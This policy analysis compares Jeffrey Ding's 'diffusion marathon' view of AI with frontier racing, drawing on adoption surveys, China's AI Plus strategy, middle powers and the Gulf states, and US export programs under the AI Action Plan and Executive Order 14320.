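The theory concerns general-purpose technologies, such as the steam engine, electricity and the computer, which keep improving for decades and come to be used in almost every industry. In The New Bazaar's *AI and the Global Battle for Tech Supremacy* (2024), Ding counts AI among them but not electric cars, because advances in AI will transform the electric car industry but those in electric cars do little for AI.

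A general-purpose technology adds to national power through economic growth. Firms in many industries adopt it, reorganize their work around it and become more productive, and decades of faster growth then pay for military and diplomatic influence. This reorganization is slow. The first factory owners to switch to electricity replaced the central steam engine with an electric motor but kept the shafts and belts that drove their machines. They gained little until they powered each machine separately and changed the layout of the factory.

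A country can gain more from using AI widely than from having the best AI. Suppose the leading country's AI makes each firm that uses it 30 percent more productive, but those firms produce only a fifth of national output. Output then rises by 0.2 × 30 = 6 percent. A rival whose slightly older AI adds 25 percent, in firms that produce half of its output, gains 12.5 percent. The leader would need AI that added more than 62.5 percent per firm to gain more than the rival. The argument therefore depends on the gap between models staying small, and Ding assumes that no country can monopolize innovation in a field as broad as AI.

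Ding thinks the skills of ordinary engineers largely decide how fast a technology spreads. Engineers turn a new technique into standard practice, which firms without specialists can then follow. Private companies train too few engineers because a trained worker may leave for a competitor, so governments have a reason to pay for training. Links between universities and industry also help, as does open trade, because most new ideas come from abroad. Ding (2023), in *National security and economic competitiveness implications of AI*, his testimony to the Senate Intelligence Committee, cites an estimate that 93 percent of productivity gains in rich countries come from knowledge that originated in other countries.

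He bases the theory on past industrial revolutions. France produced many of the first one's breakthroughs, but Britain had more people who understood applied mechanics. Between 1870 and 1913 the best American chemistry students went to Germany for their doctorates, while the United States pulled ahead by training more mechanical engineers. By 1970 the Soviet Union spent a larger share of its national output on research than any other country, but it could not get the results into ordinary firms.

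Ding's argument rests on only three industrial revolutions, and none of those technologies could do research on itself. Ding also told the senators that his argument was mainly about economic growth. He accepted that a focus on invention might be right for military power.

### The diffusion marathon

In RAND's *Running the Right Artificial Intelligence Race* (2025), Ding applies the theory to American policy and argues that the United States is preparing for the wrong race. In an interview with the South China Morning Post, part of which appears in *China vs. USA* (2026), he calls the short race to AGI that many national security officials imagine an "innovation sprint". He wants the country to prepare for a "diffusion marathon", in which the United States and China spread AI through their own economies over decades, with no obvious finish line. He would judge progress by whether advances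 from the leading labs reach small and medium-sized businesses in places like Iowa or the inland Chinese province of Qinghai.

The RAND paper is mostly a plan for a national diffusion strategy. Ding's earlier testimony and interview give a good idea of the measures he favors:

- more support for community colleges that teach AI engineering;
- applied technology centers and field services that help small businesses adopt AI;
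- full funding for the workforce programs in the CHIPS and Science Act of 2022, which received much less money than its chip factories;
- internships that universities and industry pay for jointly, as in Canada;
- a revived Office of Technology Assessment, which advised Congress until 1995.

None of these measures needs a large share of the country's best chips, so a government could adopt them all and still race for the frontier.

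### Why use lags behind invention

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton University, also expect AI's effects to take decades. Their 2025 essay *AI as Normal Technology* uses "normal" to group AI with electricity and the internet, which changed the world gradually.

People often confuse four processes in the development and spread of a technology. Invention produces new methods, and innovation turns them into products. Adoption is one person's or firm's decision to use a product. Diffusion is the wider social process through which adoption grows, sometimes with changes to laws and to how firms are organized. Narayanan's *AI as Normal Technology*, a set of slides for a World Bank conference, illustrates these with programming. Large language models are the invention, and an AI code editor is the product. Some people already use such products to make simple apps,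 and software might eventually adapt to each user.

A lab can release a better model every few months, but a software company still has to build something reliable with it, and a profession may take years to change its rules. Fast progress in models is therefore a poor guide to when the economy will change.

AI adoption is slowest where mistakes can kill people. Narayanan and Kapoor attribute the delay to limits on how fast institutions, organizations and regulators can move. An advertising agency can try a new model one afternoon and drop it the next day if the slogans are bad. A hospital that wants AI to read scans needs evidence from its own patients, approval from a regulator and clarity about who is liable when the system misses a tumor. A better model helps with the evidence but doesn't settle approval or liability. An adoption-first government can pay for trials and clarify liability,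 but removing every delay would be unwise because some come from checks that catch systems that don't work.

### What the surveys measured

American surveys from 2025 and 2026 put AI adoption between 11 and 86 percent, mostly because they asked different people different questions. The best-known is the Census Bureau's survey of firms, which runs every two weeks. Until November 2025, the bureau asked whether a firm used AI in producing goods or services. It then began asking about use in any business function (Federal Reserve, 2026). Mint's *Investors expect AI use to soar. That's not happening* covers the old question and two surveys of individuals. The first results from the new question are in *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion* (2026), and later figures are in the Census Bureau's *Large Firms With at Least 20 Employees Biggest AI Users* (2026).

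Two other surveys covered business leaders. @IT's *AIで生産性は上がらない？* (2026) summarizes, in Japanese, a survey of executives in the United States, Britain, Germany and Australia that the National Bureau of Economic Research (NBER) published. The Tribune's *AI adoption among US small businesses reaches 86 pc* (2026) reports on a Goldman Sachs survey of former participants in the bank's training program for small businesses.

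| Source and survey date | Who answered | What counted as use | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mint, autumn 2025 | Firms, in the old Census survey | AI in producing goods or services, in the past two weeks | 11 percent, weighted by employment |
| Mint, August 2025 | Working-age adults | Generative AI at work every day | 12.6 percent, up from 12.1 a year earlier |
| Mint, September 2025 | Individuals | Generative AI at work | 37 percent, down from 46 in June |
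| *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion*, November 2025 to January 2026 | Nationally representative firms | AI in any business function | 18 percent, or 32 weighted by employment |
| @IT, November 2025 to January 2026 | Executives at about 6,000 firms in four countries | Any AI technology | 69 percent, and 78 in the United States |
| Census Bureau, May 2026 | Firms | AI in any business function | 19.8 percent |
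| The Tribune, August 2026 | 2,473 alumni of the Goldman Sachs program | AI tools in the business | 86 percent |

When the Census question changed, the employment-weighted share of firms using AI went from 11 percent to 32 percent. Poleg, in *Firms using AI*, warns against reading the jump as growth in adoption. The weighted figure means only that firms using AI employ 32 percent of workers, many of whom may never use it. The 18 and 78 percent figures for American firms come from the same winter. Part of the gap is probably because the NBER survey also counts older kinds of machine learning, and because a plain count consists mostly of small firms, which use AI less.

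The new Census question gives the best evidence on the trend. It shows AI use growing steadily, by about two percentage points between the winter and May 2026. Use varies greatly by industry. In May it was about 40 percent in information businesses and 14 percent in retail. Use in information and finance had not changed significantly since December.

Most firms that use AI have barely reorganized around it. *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion* reports that 57 percent of them use it in three or fewer business functions. The NC Department of Commerce's *How North Carolina Businesses Are Using Artificial Intelligence* finds that most AI-using businesses in the state have made no operational changes to support it. Even among Goldman Sachs' enthusiastic alumni, only 18 percent of users had fully integrated AI into their core operations.

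The effect on productivity has been correspondingly small. In the NBER survey, 89 percent of firms reported no effect over the past three years. Klement, in *High hopes*, puts the average gain at about 0.3 percent and the gain executives expect over the next three years at 1.4 percent. Executives can only estimate these effects, and they answered before most of the new models of 2026 came out. But the results are what Ding's theory would predict for a technology early in its spread.

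### Does China or the United States lead in adoption?

Anthropic argues that if Chinese and American models were equally good, China would put them to use faster, so the United States needs a clear lead in the models themselves. Ding, by contrast, says China has a "diffusion deficit", meaning that it is much better at producing new technology than at spreading it. In his testimony he split a 2020 index of national innovation into measures of innovation and measures of diffusion. China's average world rank was 13.8 on innovation and 47.2 on diffusion, while the American averages were 11.9 and 26.9. He also counted 159 universities in the United States and 29 in China with at least one researcher who had published at a leading AI conference.

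This evidence is several years old, and much of it concerns technologies other than AI. Ding and two co-authors also wrote in 2023 that Chinese language models were years behind, but that lag has since shrunk to months. McDonald and Burrows, by contrast, think China may already be years ahead in deployment, citing its factories, ports, power grids and hospitals.

Surveys of AI use don't settle the matter. CSIS's *Hedged Bets on the U.S.-China AI Race*, from the Center for Strategic and International Studies in Washington, compares three of them:

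- In a July 2024 survey by the software company SAS and Coleman Parkes Research, 83 percent of Chinese organizations used generative AI, compared with 65 percent of American ones, though slightly more American organizations had fully implemented it.
- McKinsey found in March 2025 that commercial use was almost equal, at 56 percent of organizations in Greater China and 57 percent in North America.
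- Microsoft estimated in November 2025 that 26.3 percent of working-age Americans used AI, compared with 15.4 percent of working-age Chinese.

Even the Microsoft figures support either country's claim to lead. A larger share of Americans use AI, but the figures imply that China has more users, about 150 million to America's 58 million. Ding's theory is about productivity, so the share matters more than the number of users, but what people do with AI matters more than either. China had five times as many factory robots as the United States in 2024, while American firms use cloud computing much more. A government could reasonably conclude that China leads in factories and the United States in offices, but not that China would win on adoption generally if the two countries' models were equal. That makes Anthropic's argument somewhat less urgent.

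### Use at home and use abroad

Ding is concerned with how widely AI spreads within a country's own economy, whereas Sriram Krishnan is concerned with market share among customers worldwide. A government can succeed at one and fail at the other. For example, Airbnb runs its customer service on Qwen, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Alibaba. Ding's standard would treat this as American diffusion because it makes an American company more productive, while Krishnan's would treat it as a lost sale for American AI.

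If an Indonesian bank adopts an American model, the American developer earns revenue, but the productivity gain goes to Indonesia. Ding's historical evidence therefore doesn't show that the United States would grow faster by selling AI abroad. He credits the Trump administration's AI Action Plan with recognizing slow adoption as a bottleneck, but says the administration's policies as a whole have damaged America's ability to spread AI at home.

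The case for foreign customers has to rest on other benefits. Besides earning money for research, a country whose technology is widely used may gain a say over standards and some influence over its customers. *Open Models, Soft Power, and the Spectrum of U.S.-China Artificial Intelligence Competition* (Daniels and Dohmen, 2026) makes a similar argument. It calls for the United States to support its own open models, encourage permissive licenses and adjust export controls to counter the influence China hopes to gain by spreading its technology. These benefits may be large, but past industrial revolutions don't provide the evidence for them that they do for adoption at home, so Ding's conclusion isn't enough on its own to justify financing data centers abroad.

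### Could AI spread faster this time?

Factories had to rewire for electricity, while most offices can start using AI through software they already have. Microsoft claims that AI is spreading faster than any earlier general-purpose technology. In the NBER survey, the share of British firms using AI rose from 61 to 71 percent in less than a year.

Narayanan and Kapoor reply that counting users exaggerates how fast AI is spreading, because many people use it only occasionally. *AI is Not Normal Technology*, oliviahelens's critique of their essay, quotes the figure they rely on, that generative AI accounted for 0.5 to 3.5 percent of work hours. The executives in the NBER survey used it for an average of an hour and a half a week.

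Spending suggests that use has since become much heavier. When Mint described corporate adoption as stagnant in late 2025, the whole industry was earning about $50 billion a year from AI. By August 2026, Anthropic alone was earning at a higher rate. Much of that money may come from software companies, where AI is most useful, so it is weak evidence of heavier use in hospitals or shops. But it shows that existing users can buy far more AI even when surveys show few new users.

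An AI that can do everything a remote employee does is a more serious challenge to the slow forecast. A firm could give it an account and a manager, as it would a new hire, without redesigning anything. The AI could also do much of the reorganizing itself by connecting old software, rewriting procedures and training the staff.

Ding answers with an experiment at OpenAI, whose engineers built a software product without writing any of the code by hand. According to ChinAI, the team of three spent every Friday for a time cleaning up bad AI output. Their main job became designing the AI agents' working environment, specifying the agents' incentives and building feedback loops to monitor them. Ding expects similar adjustments across a whole economy or army to take a long time. The example can also support the view that adjustment will be quick, since the three engineers did change how they worked.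 New firms that start with AI workers have no old habits to give up and could take customers from established firms that adapt slowly.

How much time an AI worker saves would depend on what causes the delay. Suppose a hospital needs 6 months to connect an AI system to its records, 12 months for trials and approval, and 18 months to retrain staff and change procedures. If an AI worker makes the connection in a few days and halves the time for retraining and new procedures, the total falls from 36 months to about 21. With the same help, an advertising agency that needs no approval, and would otherwise spend 6 months on the connection and 6 on retraining, would go from 12 months to about 3. AI might transform unregulated office work within a few years while medicine and transport take much longer.

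Adoption policy is most valuable in the middle of the range of forecasts for how fast AI will spread. If AI spreads almost instantly, firms won't need the government's help to adopt it. If it takes decades whatever the government does, the technology may be very different by the time the benefits arrive. Ding's measures help most if diffusion is slow but training and advice can speed it up. History suggests that they can, but nobody has yet measured how much they would speed up AI adoption.

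Faster adoption would also help pay for frontier development. Mint cites a JPMorgan Chase estimate that technology companies need about $650 billion a year in AI revenue to justify what they plan to spend on infrastructure by 2030. CSIS's *It's Time for AI Policy to Get Serious* argues that the American strategy of expanding supply will succeed only if the rest of the economy creates enough demand quickly. Even a government that puts the frontier first therefore has a reason to promote adoption if it relies on private investors.

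### When a few users are enough

Some uses of AI, such as AI research, could change the balance of power before most of the economy has adopted it. The speed-up METR found at Anthropic took place inside one company, and a software intelligence explosion could begin there without any factory or hospital changing how it works.

Ding discussed this objection in his New Bazaar interview, describing the fear that a fast takeoff could give one country the equivalent of 100 million programmers, able to launch cyberattacks and win a decisive military advantage. He admitted it was hard to say who was right. He makes predictions from earlier technologies, while his critics rely on what they see inside the labs, and he thinks policy should draw on both. That was a fair position in 2024, but the evidence from the labs has become stronger since, and we can learn little from the history of electricity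 about a technology that speeds up its own development.

He has a better reply on military power. An army may field a new system long before all its branches and units can use it, because people have to train with it, maintain it and change their plans around it. This delay protects a rival against a sudden revolution in tanks or logistics, but it offers little protection against hacking, which may take only a small team with a good model.

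Transformer's *The many contradictions of Jensen Huang* therefore considers even a seven-month American lead critical, because it gives the government and companies time to strengthen their defenses before others have the same abilities. But far more people have to act to defend than to attack. If AI finds a dangerous flaw in a program that 10,000 organizations use, and 90 percent of them install the fix within a month, attackers still have 1,000 targets. Ding notes that when the software developer Mozilla worked with Anthropic's Mythos, it found that many of its systems were already fairly well protected. A small hospital or water company is unlikely to be as well prepared, and a lead at the frontier will not protect it until it installs the fixes.

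## What China and the smaller powers are betting on

Ding wants the United States to prepare for a diffusion marathon, and China's official plans already look like preparations for one. A country's policy is imperfect evidence of the forecast its government acts on, because governments also settle for what they can afford.

### The AI Plus initiative

In August 2025 China's cabinet, the State Council (2025), launched AI Plus, a program to bring AI into science, industry, consumer goods, public services, government and international cooperation. The council wants smart devices and AI agents to reach a "penetration rate" above 70 percent by 2027 and above 90 percent by 2030. It wants AI to have transformed the whole economy and society by 2035.

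These dates make sense if the government expects gradual progress. A government that expected superhuman AI researchers in 2027 would have little reason to set adoption targets for 2030. The targets are easier to meet than they look, because the devices counted include phones, cars, home appliances and wearables. China could get close to 70 percent as people replaced their phones, even if no factory became more productive.

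The ministries' plan for manufacturing is more demanding. *Implementation Opinions on the "AI + Manufacturing" Special Initiative*, translated by Georgetown University's research center CSET, calls for 1,000 model enterprises and a world-leading open-source ecosystem. It also sets targets for individual production processes in industries such as shipbuilding, steel and textiles.

Hao Chen and Meg Rithmire of Harvard University call this a "diffusion-forward" strategy in an April 2026 working paper, summarized in HBS AI Institute's *The AI Race Goes Global*. They describe an "investor-state" that buys shares in companies through more than 2,000 government funds, while local officials turn the central government's targets into projects. The city of Liuzhou, for example, invested 200 million yuan in the humanoid robot maker UBTECH to bring it into the local car industry's supply chain. UBTECH's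 plant there reportedly produced its first Walker S2 robot in June 2025 and its thousandth in December.

Those thousand robots are better evidence that China can build robots than that the robots are useful. In the Rajawali Foundation Institute for Asia's *Q&A with Hao Chen*, Chen says the robots' hands are still clumsy and that models trained on text are poor at judging distance and movement. He thinks solving these problems could take five to ten years.

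The state also pays for computing. AI Plus supports a national computing network, AI chips and very large clusters, but local governments have built more than they can use. TechRadar's *Xi Jinping pushes China's AI ambition but warns against idle capacity* (2026) reports that the authorities have begun selling surplus computing power and that Xi has warned provinces against reckless spending. Enikos' *Σι Τζινπίνγκ*, a Greek summary of New York Times reporting, cites economists' estimate that state-guided funds put more than $184 billion into Chinese AI companies between 2000 and 2023. By comparison, private investors put $285 billion into American AI in 2025.

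Open models are the most visible part of the strategy abroad. The State Council promotes open-source AI as an "international public good" and encourages universities to give students credit for contributing to it. A government that expected the best model to bring a decisive advantage would have reason to stop its companies from giving their best models away. But a follower loses less than a leader by publishing its models, so this policy too may reflect China's position in the race more than its forecast.

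Fear of unemployment could slow AI Plus. Lawfare's *The Political Limits of China’s AI Diffusion Ambitions* (2026) describes a 2025 case in which a Beijing company replaced an employee with an automated system. The court ruled that automation did not justify the dismissal and that the company should first have tried to renegotiate his contract, retrain him or give him other work. If other courts rule the same way, some firms that adopt AI will not save the labor costs that would have paid for it.

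### Is Beijing racing for the frontier?

In *Sprinters, Marathoners & Skeptics on the Future of AI & Power* (2025), Joseph Webster of the Atlantic Council, an American think tank, divides AI strategists into sprinters, who expect AGI very soon, marathoners, who expect AI to spread one sector at a time, and skeptics. He found few sprinters in China apart from DeepSeek, and little public evidence that the state considered an AGI breakthrough a serious threat in the medium term. China was building fewer AI data centers than the United States, and many of its centers reportedly stood unused. However, he thinks Chinese technologists have reason to hide any optimism about AGI, because the Communist Party fears AGI could create rival centers of power, so their silence is weak evidence of what they expect.

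Johnson (2025) argues in *AGI Has Quietly Become Central to Beijing's AI Strategy* that the Party treats frontier research and adoption as inseparable. In 2020 the Beijing city government and two national ministries backed a new institute for general AI. In 2023 the city promised to explore "new paths toward AGI", and in April 2025 Xi told the Politburo to seize the decisive opportunity in AI. Alibaba's chief executive has called AGI a certainty and superintelligence the ultimate goal.

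Johnson's claim that AI Plus in effect made applied AGI a national benchmark is less well supported. The policy's numerical targets concern devices and agents, and its clauses on better models, chips and computing clusters do not mention AGI. But those clauses support his broader point, because they commit the state to frontier research as well as adoption.

Translation adds to the confusion. The Five-Year Plan that China adopted in March 2026 promises, in less than half a sentence of its 140 pages, to "explore development paths for general artificial intelligence". Trivium China's *What China’s 15th Five-Year Plan says about AGI, chips, and self-reliance* calls this the first explicit reference to AGI in a major national policy document, though a cautious one. But a commenter on the LessWrong post *China declares AGI development to be a part of 5-year plan* points out that the same Chinese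 phrase has appeared in AI plans since 2017 and may mean only "general-purpose AI".

The labs are much less ambiguous. DeepSeek wants to at least double the size of every department and become a "driving force" in developing AGI, according to Semafor's *Chinese AI firms scale aggressively to compete with US*. Z.ai's co-founder Tang Jie told employees in July 2026 that the company would spend two years on AI that can improve itself, according to Mint's *China also thinks AI could kill us* (2026). In September, Z.ai set aside about 60 percent of the net proceeds of a $5 billion fundraising round for its next models and a "fully self-training system".

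CNA's *Chinese researchers map out five-stage plan for AI to improve* describes a September paper by researchers from ByteDance, Tsinghua University and other institutions. In the first stage, AI carries out improvements that engineers have designed, and in the last it keeps refining the methods it uses to improve itself. The paper gives no dates. In *Trump on superintelligence*, jacquesthibs (2026) has the impression that Chinese companies increasingly believe in AGI but not yet in superintelligence. If so, many of them expect a fairly short timeline and a slow takeoff, and a lab that expects this can aim for AGI without believing that coming second means losing.

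The state has also begun to push the labs toward particular frontier abilities. Mint reports that the hacking ability of Anthropic's Mythos alarmed Beijing, and that officials pressed Chinese companies to match it. Z.ai claimed in August that it had matched Mythos's hacking ability. That claim needs independent testing, since CAISI found an earlier Z.ai model weaker than the company had suggested.

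This evidence suggests that the labs are pursuing AGI with the state's approval, while most of the state's targets are for using AI. It doesn't support the claim that Beijing is indifferent to the frontier, or that it has started a crash program to reach it first.

### Choice or constraint

Brookings' *China is running multiple AI races* attributes the Chinese developers' different path to both constraints on the industry and Beijing's policy focus. The break-even model helps explain why it is hard to separate the two. Suppose a shortage of chips cuts the payoff from racing in the fast world from 70 to 30, and the other payoffs stay the same:

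p* = (60 − 20) / ((60 − 20) + (30 − 10)) = 40/60 ≈ 0.67

While chips are scarce, a Chinese government that gave the fast world a 50 percent chance would put adoption first. If it had enough chips to restore the payoff of 70, the break-even probability would fall to 40 percent, and it would race on the same forecast. An adoption-first policy is therefore weak evidence of what Beijing expects as long as chips are scarce.

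China is short of chips. Foreign Affairs estimates that American firms control about 70 percent of the world's AI compute and Chinese firms about 10 percent. Yao Shunyu, a leading AI researcher at Tencent, said in January 2026 that the main bottlenecks were software and chip production, especially lithography, the printing of circuits onto silicon. But in ChinaTalk's *The All-Star Chinese AI Conversation of 2026* (2026), he gives more weight to a shortage of people willing to take risks. He says Chinese researchers can reproduce a proven method within months but prefer not to work on problems that may have no solution, a preference that more chips would not quickly change.

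Some of Beijing's behavior looks more like a choice. The *China Bulletin* (2026) of the USCC, a commission that advises the US Congress, reports that China's leadership has pressed Chinese labs to use domestic hardware. A government that wanted to reach the frontier as soon as possible would let them train on the best chips they could get. But the push for domestic chips could also be preparation for a later attempt at the frontier that Washington could not block.

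Chen says domestic suppliers' share of China's AI chip market rose from under 10 percent before the 2022 controls to nearly 50 percent three years later, and that DeepSeek has optimized its V4 model for Huawei's chips. The market share measures independence more than computing power, because it also rises when imports fall.

Limited compute probably explains the labs' behavior better than it explains AI Plus. The labs would use more compute if they had it, but China has an aging population and an enormous manufacturing sector, so it would want AI in its factories even if chips were plentiful. Pursuing robots may not mean giving up on the frontier. In *Embodied AI*, Singer and Zvenyhorodskyi (2025) describe robots as Beijing's bet on where AI dominance will come from, and robots that learn from the physical world might in theory help China reach AGI.

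### How quickly China could change course

If China is not racing, the United States can give up some speed for safety and spend more on adoption, as Sullivan and Feldman recommend for World Two. This is prudent only if Washington would notice a change in China's strategy early enough to respond.

Transformer's *How China's AI diffusion plan could backfire* calls the ability to shift resources fast the Chinese regime's greatest strength in recent decades. Chen expects any major correction to start with a signal from the top, but thinks its timing is hard to predict from outside. Beijing could redirect money and researchers within months, and although it could not build chip factories that fast, it could pool the chips it has. If five American developers equally shared their country's 70 percent of world compute, each would have 14 percent. A Chinese project that took half of China's 10 percent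 would have just over a third as much compute as one of those developers. A project that took all of it would have about 70 percent as much, but would leave no chips for AI Plus.

This is a rough comparison, because chips in scattered data centers are hard to combine for training. Still, a sudden Chinese bid would probably start well behind the American leaders unless it also stole or copied their work. The greater danger is a bid that nobody sees, and Webster mentions the possibility that China is already secretly committed to AGI.

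Each government also reacts to what it thinks the other is doing. Chen says American export controls created an "acute 'sense of urgency'" in China to build its own AI stack. When Amodei called for a slowdown in September 2026, he also urged Washington to keep the chip controls, and China's foreign ministry dismissed American calls for restraint as "fearmongering". Z.ai may be pursuing self-improving AI to avoid falling behind, but American officials could easily see the project as a reason to speed up.

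Beijing may be changing its forecast. In November *Qiushi*, the Party's theory journal, published a warning that AI could develop goals of its own in an "intelligence explosion" and threaten human survival. According to jacquesthibs, some readers may take this as the journal's own view, and the warning did not include a call to slow down. Still, the idea of fast takeoff has reached official circles in China, and leaders who took it seriously might either slow down or start to race.

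### Countries without frontier labs

The frontier is out of reach for most governments. In *The AI Divide*, Winter-Levy and Leicht (2026) calculate that the United States and China have 90 percent of the world's computing power, 70 percent of its top machine learning researchers and more than twice as much AI investment as all other countries combined. The leaders' advantages also compound, because better models attract users whose payments buy more compute. France and Canada have their own developers, Mistral and Cohere, but American and Chinese models are more capable, and Winter-Levy and Leicht see no sign of the gap narrowing.

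Countries such as France, India and Britain can still put adoption first, using other countries' models. If Ding is right that the gains go to those who use a technology well, these countries may lose little by not having invented it. But a hospital or ministry that depends on a foreign model can lose access if another government imposes export controls or sanctions. Local data centers only partly reduce this risk, because they still need new chips and updated models.

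Winter-Levy and Leicht see three ways for smaller powers to secure access to AI, each with a risk. Britain has allied itself closely with the United States, which reportedly suspended a technology deal with it in December 2025 in a dispute over food standards. Malaysia courts investment from both the United States and China, but could lose access if the world splits into blocs. France says it wants its own AI, but if it underfunds the attempt, it could end up with expensive models that few people buy.

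They also argue that AI, unlike weapons or energy, cannot be stockpiled. That is true of a model that runs only on an American company's servers, but a country can keep a copy of an open-weight model and run it for as long as its chips last. The copy will fall behind newer models, so its value as a reserve depends on how much the last few months of progress matter.

Access is more secure when the supplier needs something in return. The Dutch company ASML has this leverage because every maker of advanced chips needs its lithography machines and continuing support. Winter-Levy and Leicht suggest that South Korea and Japan could gain similar leverage through robotics and advanced manufacturing, which turn AI's abilities into physical production. They warn that a country with valuable data may lose its leverage as soon as it sells the data.

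### The Gulf states turn to applications

In mid-2025 Saudi Arabia and the United Arab Emirates (UAE) hoped to become the world's third center of AI, with enough chips to train frontier models. The Saudi company Humain announced plans for 600,000 chips over three years, and the UAE's G42 sought 100,000 a year. In November the US government approved 35,000 Nvidia Blackwell chips for the two companies, enough for a 100-megawatt data center in each country. Just Security's *The Trump Administration Throws Gulf AI a Lifeline* (2026) reports that only a first batch had reached G42 by July 2026.

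Most new Gulf AI deals are for applications. The oil company Saudi Aramco is working with IBM on industrial AI, and G42 is developing banking tools with Spain's Santander. Saudi officials were already emphasizing applications over training new models before the war with Iran, in which Iranian drones and missiles struck data centers in Bahrain and the UAE.

The timing suggests that the Gulf states changed their strategy because of what they could obtain, whatever they thought about the arrival of AGI. The UAE may soon provide a test, since Washington lifted its chip restrictions on the country in July. If a lack of chips caused the turn to applications, G42 should go back to training its own models. If it doesn't, the war and a shortage of skilled people could still explain why, since only about 15 percent of the UAE's AI talent was educated there.

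### What short timelines would do to them

A country without a frontier lab has little reason to start one even if timelines are short, but the timeline does change what it has to secure. Over 15 years, a government can train engineers, build up its robotics industry and switch suppliers if one becomes unreliable. If transformative AI arrives in two years, the government has to rely on the contracts, alliances and chips it already has.

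A country could also lose access to the best models just when they become most valuable. Winter-Levy and Leicht warn that the great powers may take their best models off the open market once they see these as national security assets. The country could then still use older or open models, but these would fall behind quickly in a fast takeoff. It would still face cyberattacks and job losses from the newest systems, with weaker tools to defend itself.

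Even ASML's leverage depends on takeoff speed. If AI keeps needing better chips, the Netherlands can bargain over access for many years. In a software intelligence explosion, the leader could make most of its progress on chips it already owned, so threatening to withhold new chipmaking machines would have little effect until the explosion was over.

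## How United States policy since 2025 pursues both aims

How far smaller countries can rely on American chips and models depends on the US government. Since 2025, it has tried both to sell AI worldwide and to keep rivals away from the frontier. Most of the policy comes from three documents: the AI Action Plan and an executive order on AI exports, both from July 2025, and a chip rule that took effect on November 19, 2026.

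### What the Action Plan asks for

The White House's *America's AI Action Plan* (2025) recommends many measures to federal agencies. Its first chapter calls for the United States to have the world's most powerful AI systems and to lead the world in applying them, without ranking the two aims. The plan never mentions AGI and gives no date for any level of capability. The last column of this table therefore gives the forecast under which each measure makes sense, whether or not the officials who wrote the plan had that forecast in mind.

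| Measure | Aim | Forecast that would justify it |
|---|---|---|
| Faster permits and federal land for data centers, chip factories and power plants | Frontier | Compute will still decide who leads when these are finished, which for chip factories and power plants means about 2030 |
| Research into new kinds of AI and into how models work | Frontier | Present methods may not be enough, so research has time to pay off |
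| Checks on where exported chips end up, and new controls on parts for chipmaking machines | Frontier | Rivals cannot easily catch up without American technology |
| Help for AI developers against spies and hackers | Frontier | Theft is one of the quickest ways to catch up |
| Test sites where firms can try AI, and standards for fields such as health care and energy | Adoption at home | AI will spread slowly unless the government helps |
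| Frontier language models for federal employees, and automation of Pentagon workflows | Adoption at home | Existing models are already worth using |
| Retraining for workers who lose their jobs to AI | Adoption at home | Jobs will change slowly enough for people to learn new ones |
| Packages of American hardware, models and applications for foreign buyers | Exports | Customers will stay with their first supplier long enough to matter |
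| Support for open-weight models | Adoption at home and exports | The users a published model wins are worth more than the lead it gives away |

Most of these measures fit a long timeline better than a short one. The plan's account of adoption is close to Ding's. It attributes the slow adoption of AI more to large, established organizations than to any shortage of models or tools. According to the plan, health care has been slow to adopt AI because of distrust, complex regulation and a lack of clear standards. The plan proposes a "try-first" culture, in which companies test AI quickly at special sites and agree to share their data and results.

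The plan's chapter on security risks assumes that rivals will catch up quickly. It says the dangers of American frontier models are likely a preview of what foreign adversaries will have "in the near future". If so, a lead mainly gives the United States time to prepare and is a weak reason to expect lasting dominance.

The plan's aims conflict over open-weight models. It calls for leading American open models because they could become global standards, but it also calls for stopping adversaries from "free-riding on our innovation and investment". A Chinese lab can download an American open-weight model as easily as a Brazilian university can. The plan lets developers decide whether to publish their models, so the government doesn't have to resolve this conflict.

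The Biden administration had the opposite worry. Its AI Diffusion Rule of January 2025 required licenses worldwide for advanced chips, as Cleary Trade Watch's *BIS Further Restricts Exports of Artificial Intelligence and Advanced Chips to China* (2025) explains. The law firm Hogan Lovells lists 18 destinations that qualified for easier treatment, including the United States, Japan and Germany but not Poland or Israel. The rule also controlled the weights of some advanced models. It made most sense if transformative AI was near and the location of the chips would decide who held power. The Trump administration announced in May 2025 that it would not enforce the rule, and its Action Plan treated unmet foreign demand as the greater danger because buyers would turn to rivals. That fear is better founded for models than for chips. China can offer open-weight models to everyone, but it has too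 few advanced chips to replace Nvidia in many countries at once.

### What an export package must contain

Executive Order 14320, which the Federal Register's *Promoting the Export of the American AI Technology Stack* (2025) prints in full, turned the plan's export chapter into a program. It told the Commerce Department to invite groups of companies, called consortia, to offer complete AI systems to foreign buyers. Each "full-stack" package needs five layers:

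- hardware and infrastructure, such as chips, servers, storage, networking and cloud services;
- tools for collecting, preparing and labeling data;
- AI models;
- security for the models and the systems around them;
- applications for particular uses, such as education, health care or farming.

A health ministry that bought such a package might get a data center, software to organize its patient records, a language model, protection against hackers, and a program that helps doctors read scans. It could also buy only some of these.

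The International Trade Administration, the part of the Commerce Department that promotes exports, sets out the detailed conditions in *American AI Exports Program; Call for Proposals for Pre-Set Consortia* (2026). A "pre-set" consortium is a standing team that can offer all five layers, and it can apply before it has a customer. Its lead company, or anchor member, must be American and have no foreign parent. The largest supplier by value in each layer must belong to the consortium.

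The Commerce Department presumes that a package has enough American hardware if at least 51 percent of its hardware value comes from manufacturing in the United States. This threshold could be hard to meet with chips from Taiwanese factories, but a package that falls short can still qualify. Americans must normally own and control at least 51 percent of any company whose model is in the package. A foreign open-weight model is also acceptable if an American-owned company adapts, secures and supports it.

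The program excludes Chinese open-weight models, along with members, subcontractors and local partners from China and other "countries of concern". This partly addresses Dean Ball's worry about American-funded data centers running Chinese models. But the ban covers what the consortium supplies, so a buyer that owns its data center could still install a Chinese model later.

Foreign firms from friendly countries can join. In exceptional cases, one may supply the model or most of the hardware as a "National Champion Enterprise", but only in a package for its own country. A package for France, for example, might use a model from Mistral. This is a sensible concession to governments that want some AI of their own, but the United States gives up part of the market share that the program is supposed to win.

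### How Commerce chooses, and what the winners get

Commerce first checks that an application is complete. It then consults the Departments of State, Energy and War (the renamed Defense Department) and the White House science office, and the commerce secretary decides whether the package serves the national interest. Commerce uses no scoring formula and has no fixed number of places to fill. Applicants must name their target markets and the foreign competition there. Their case is stronger where American support could sway a buyer choosing between American technology and technology from a country of concern.

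Successful consortia join a menu that American officials show to foreign buyers. They can get introductions to foreign governments, faster processing of export licenses and priority referrals to federal lenders. The order lists the available financial tools, including loans, loan guarantees, equity investments, political risk insurance and money for feasibility studies. A consortium on the menu may still fail to get a license, a loan or a customer, and the order provides no new money.

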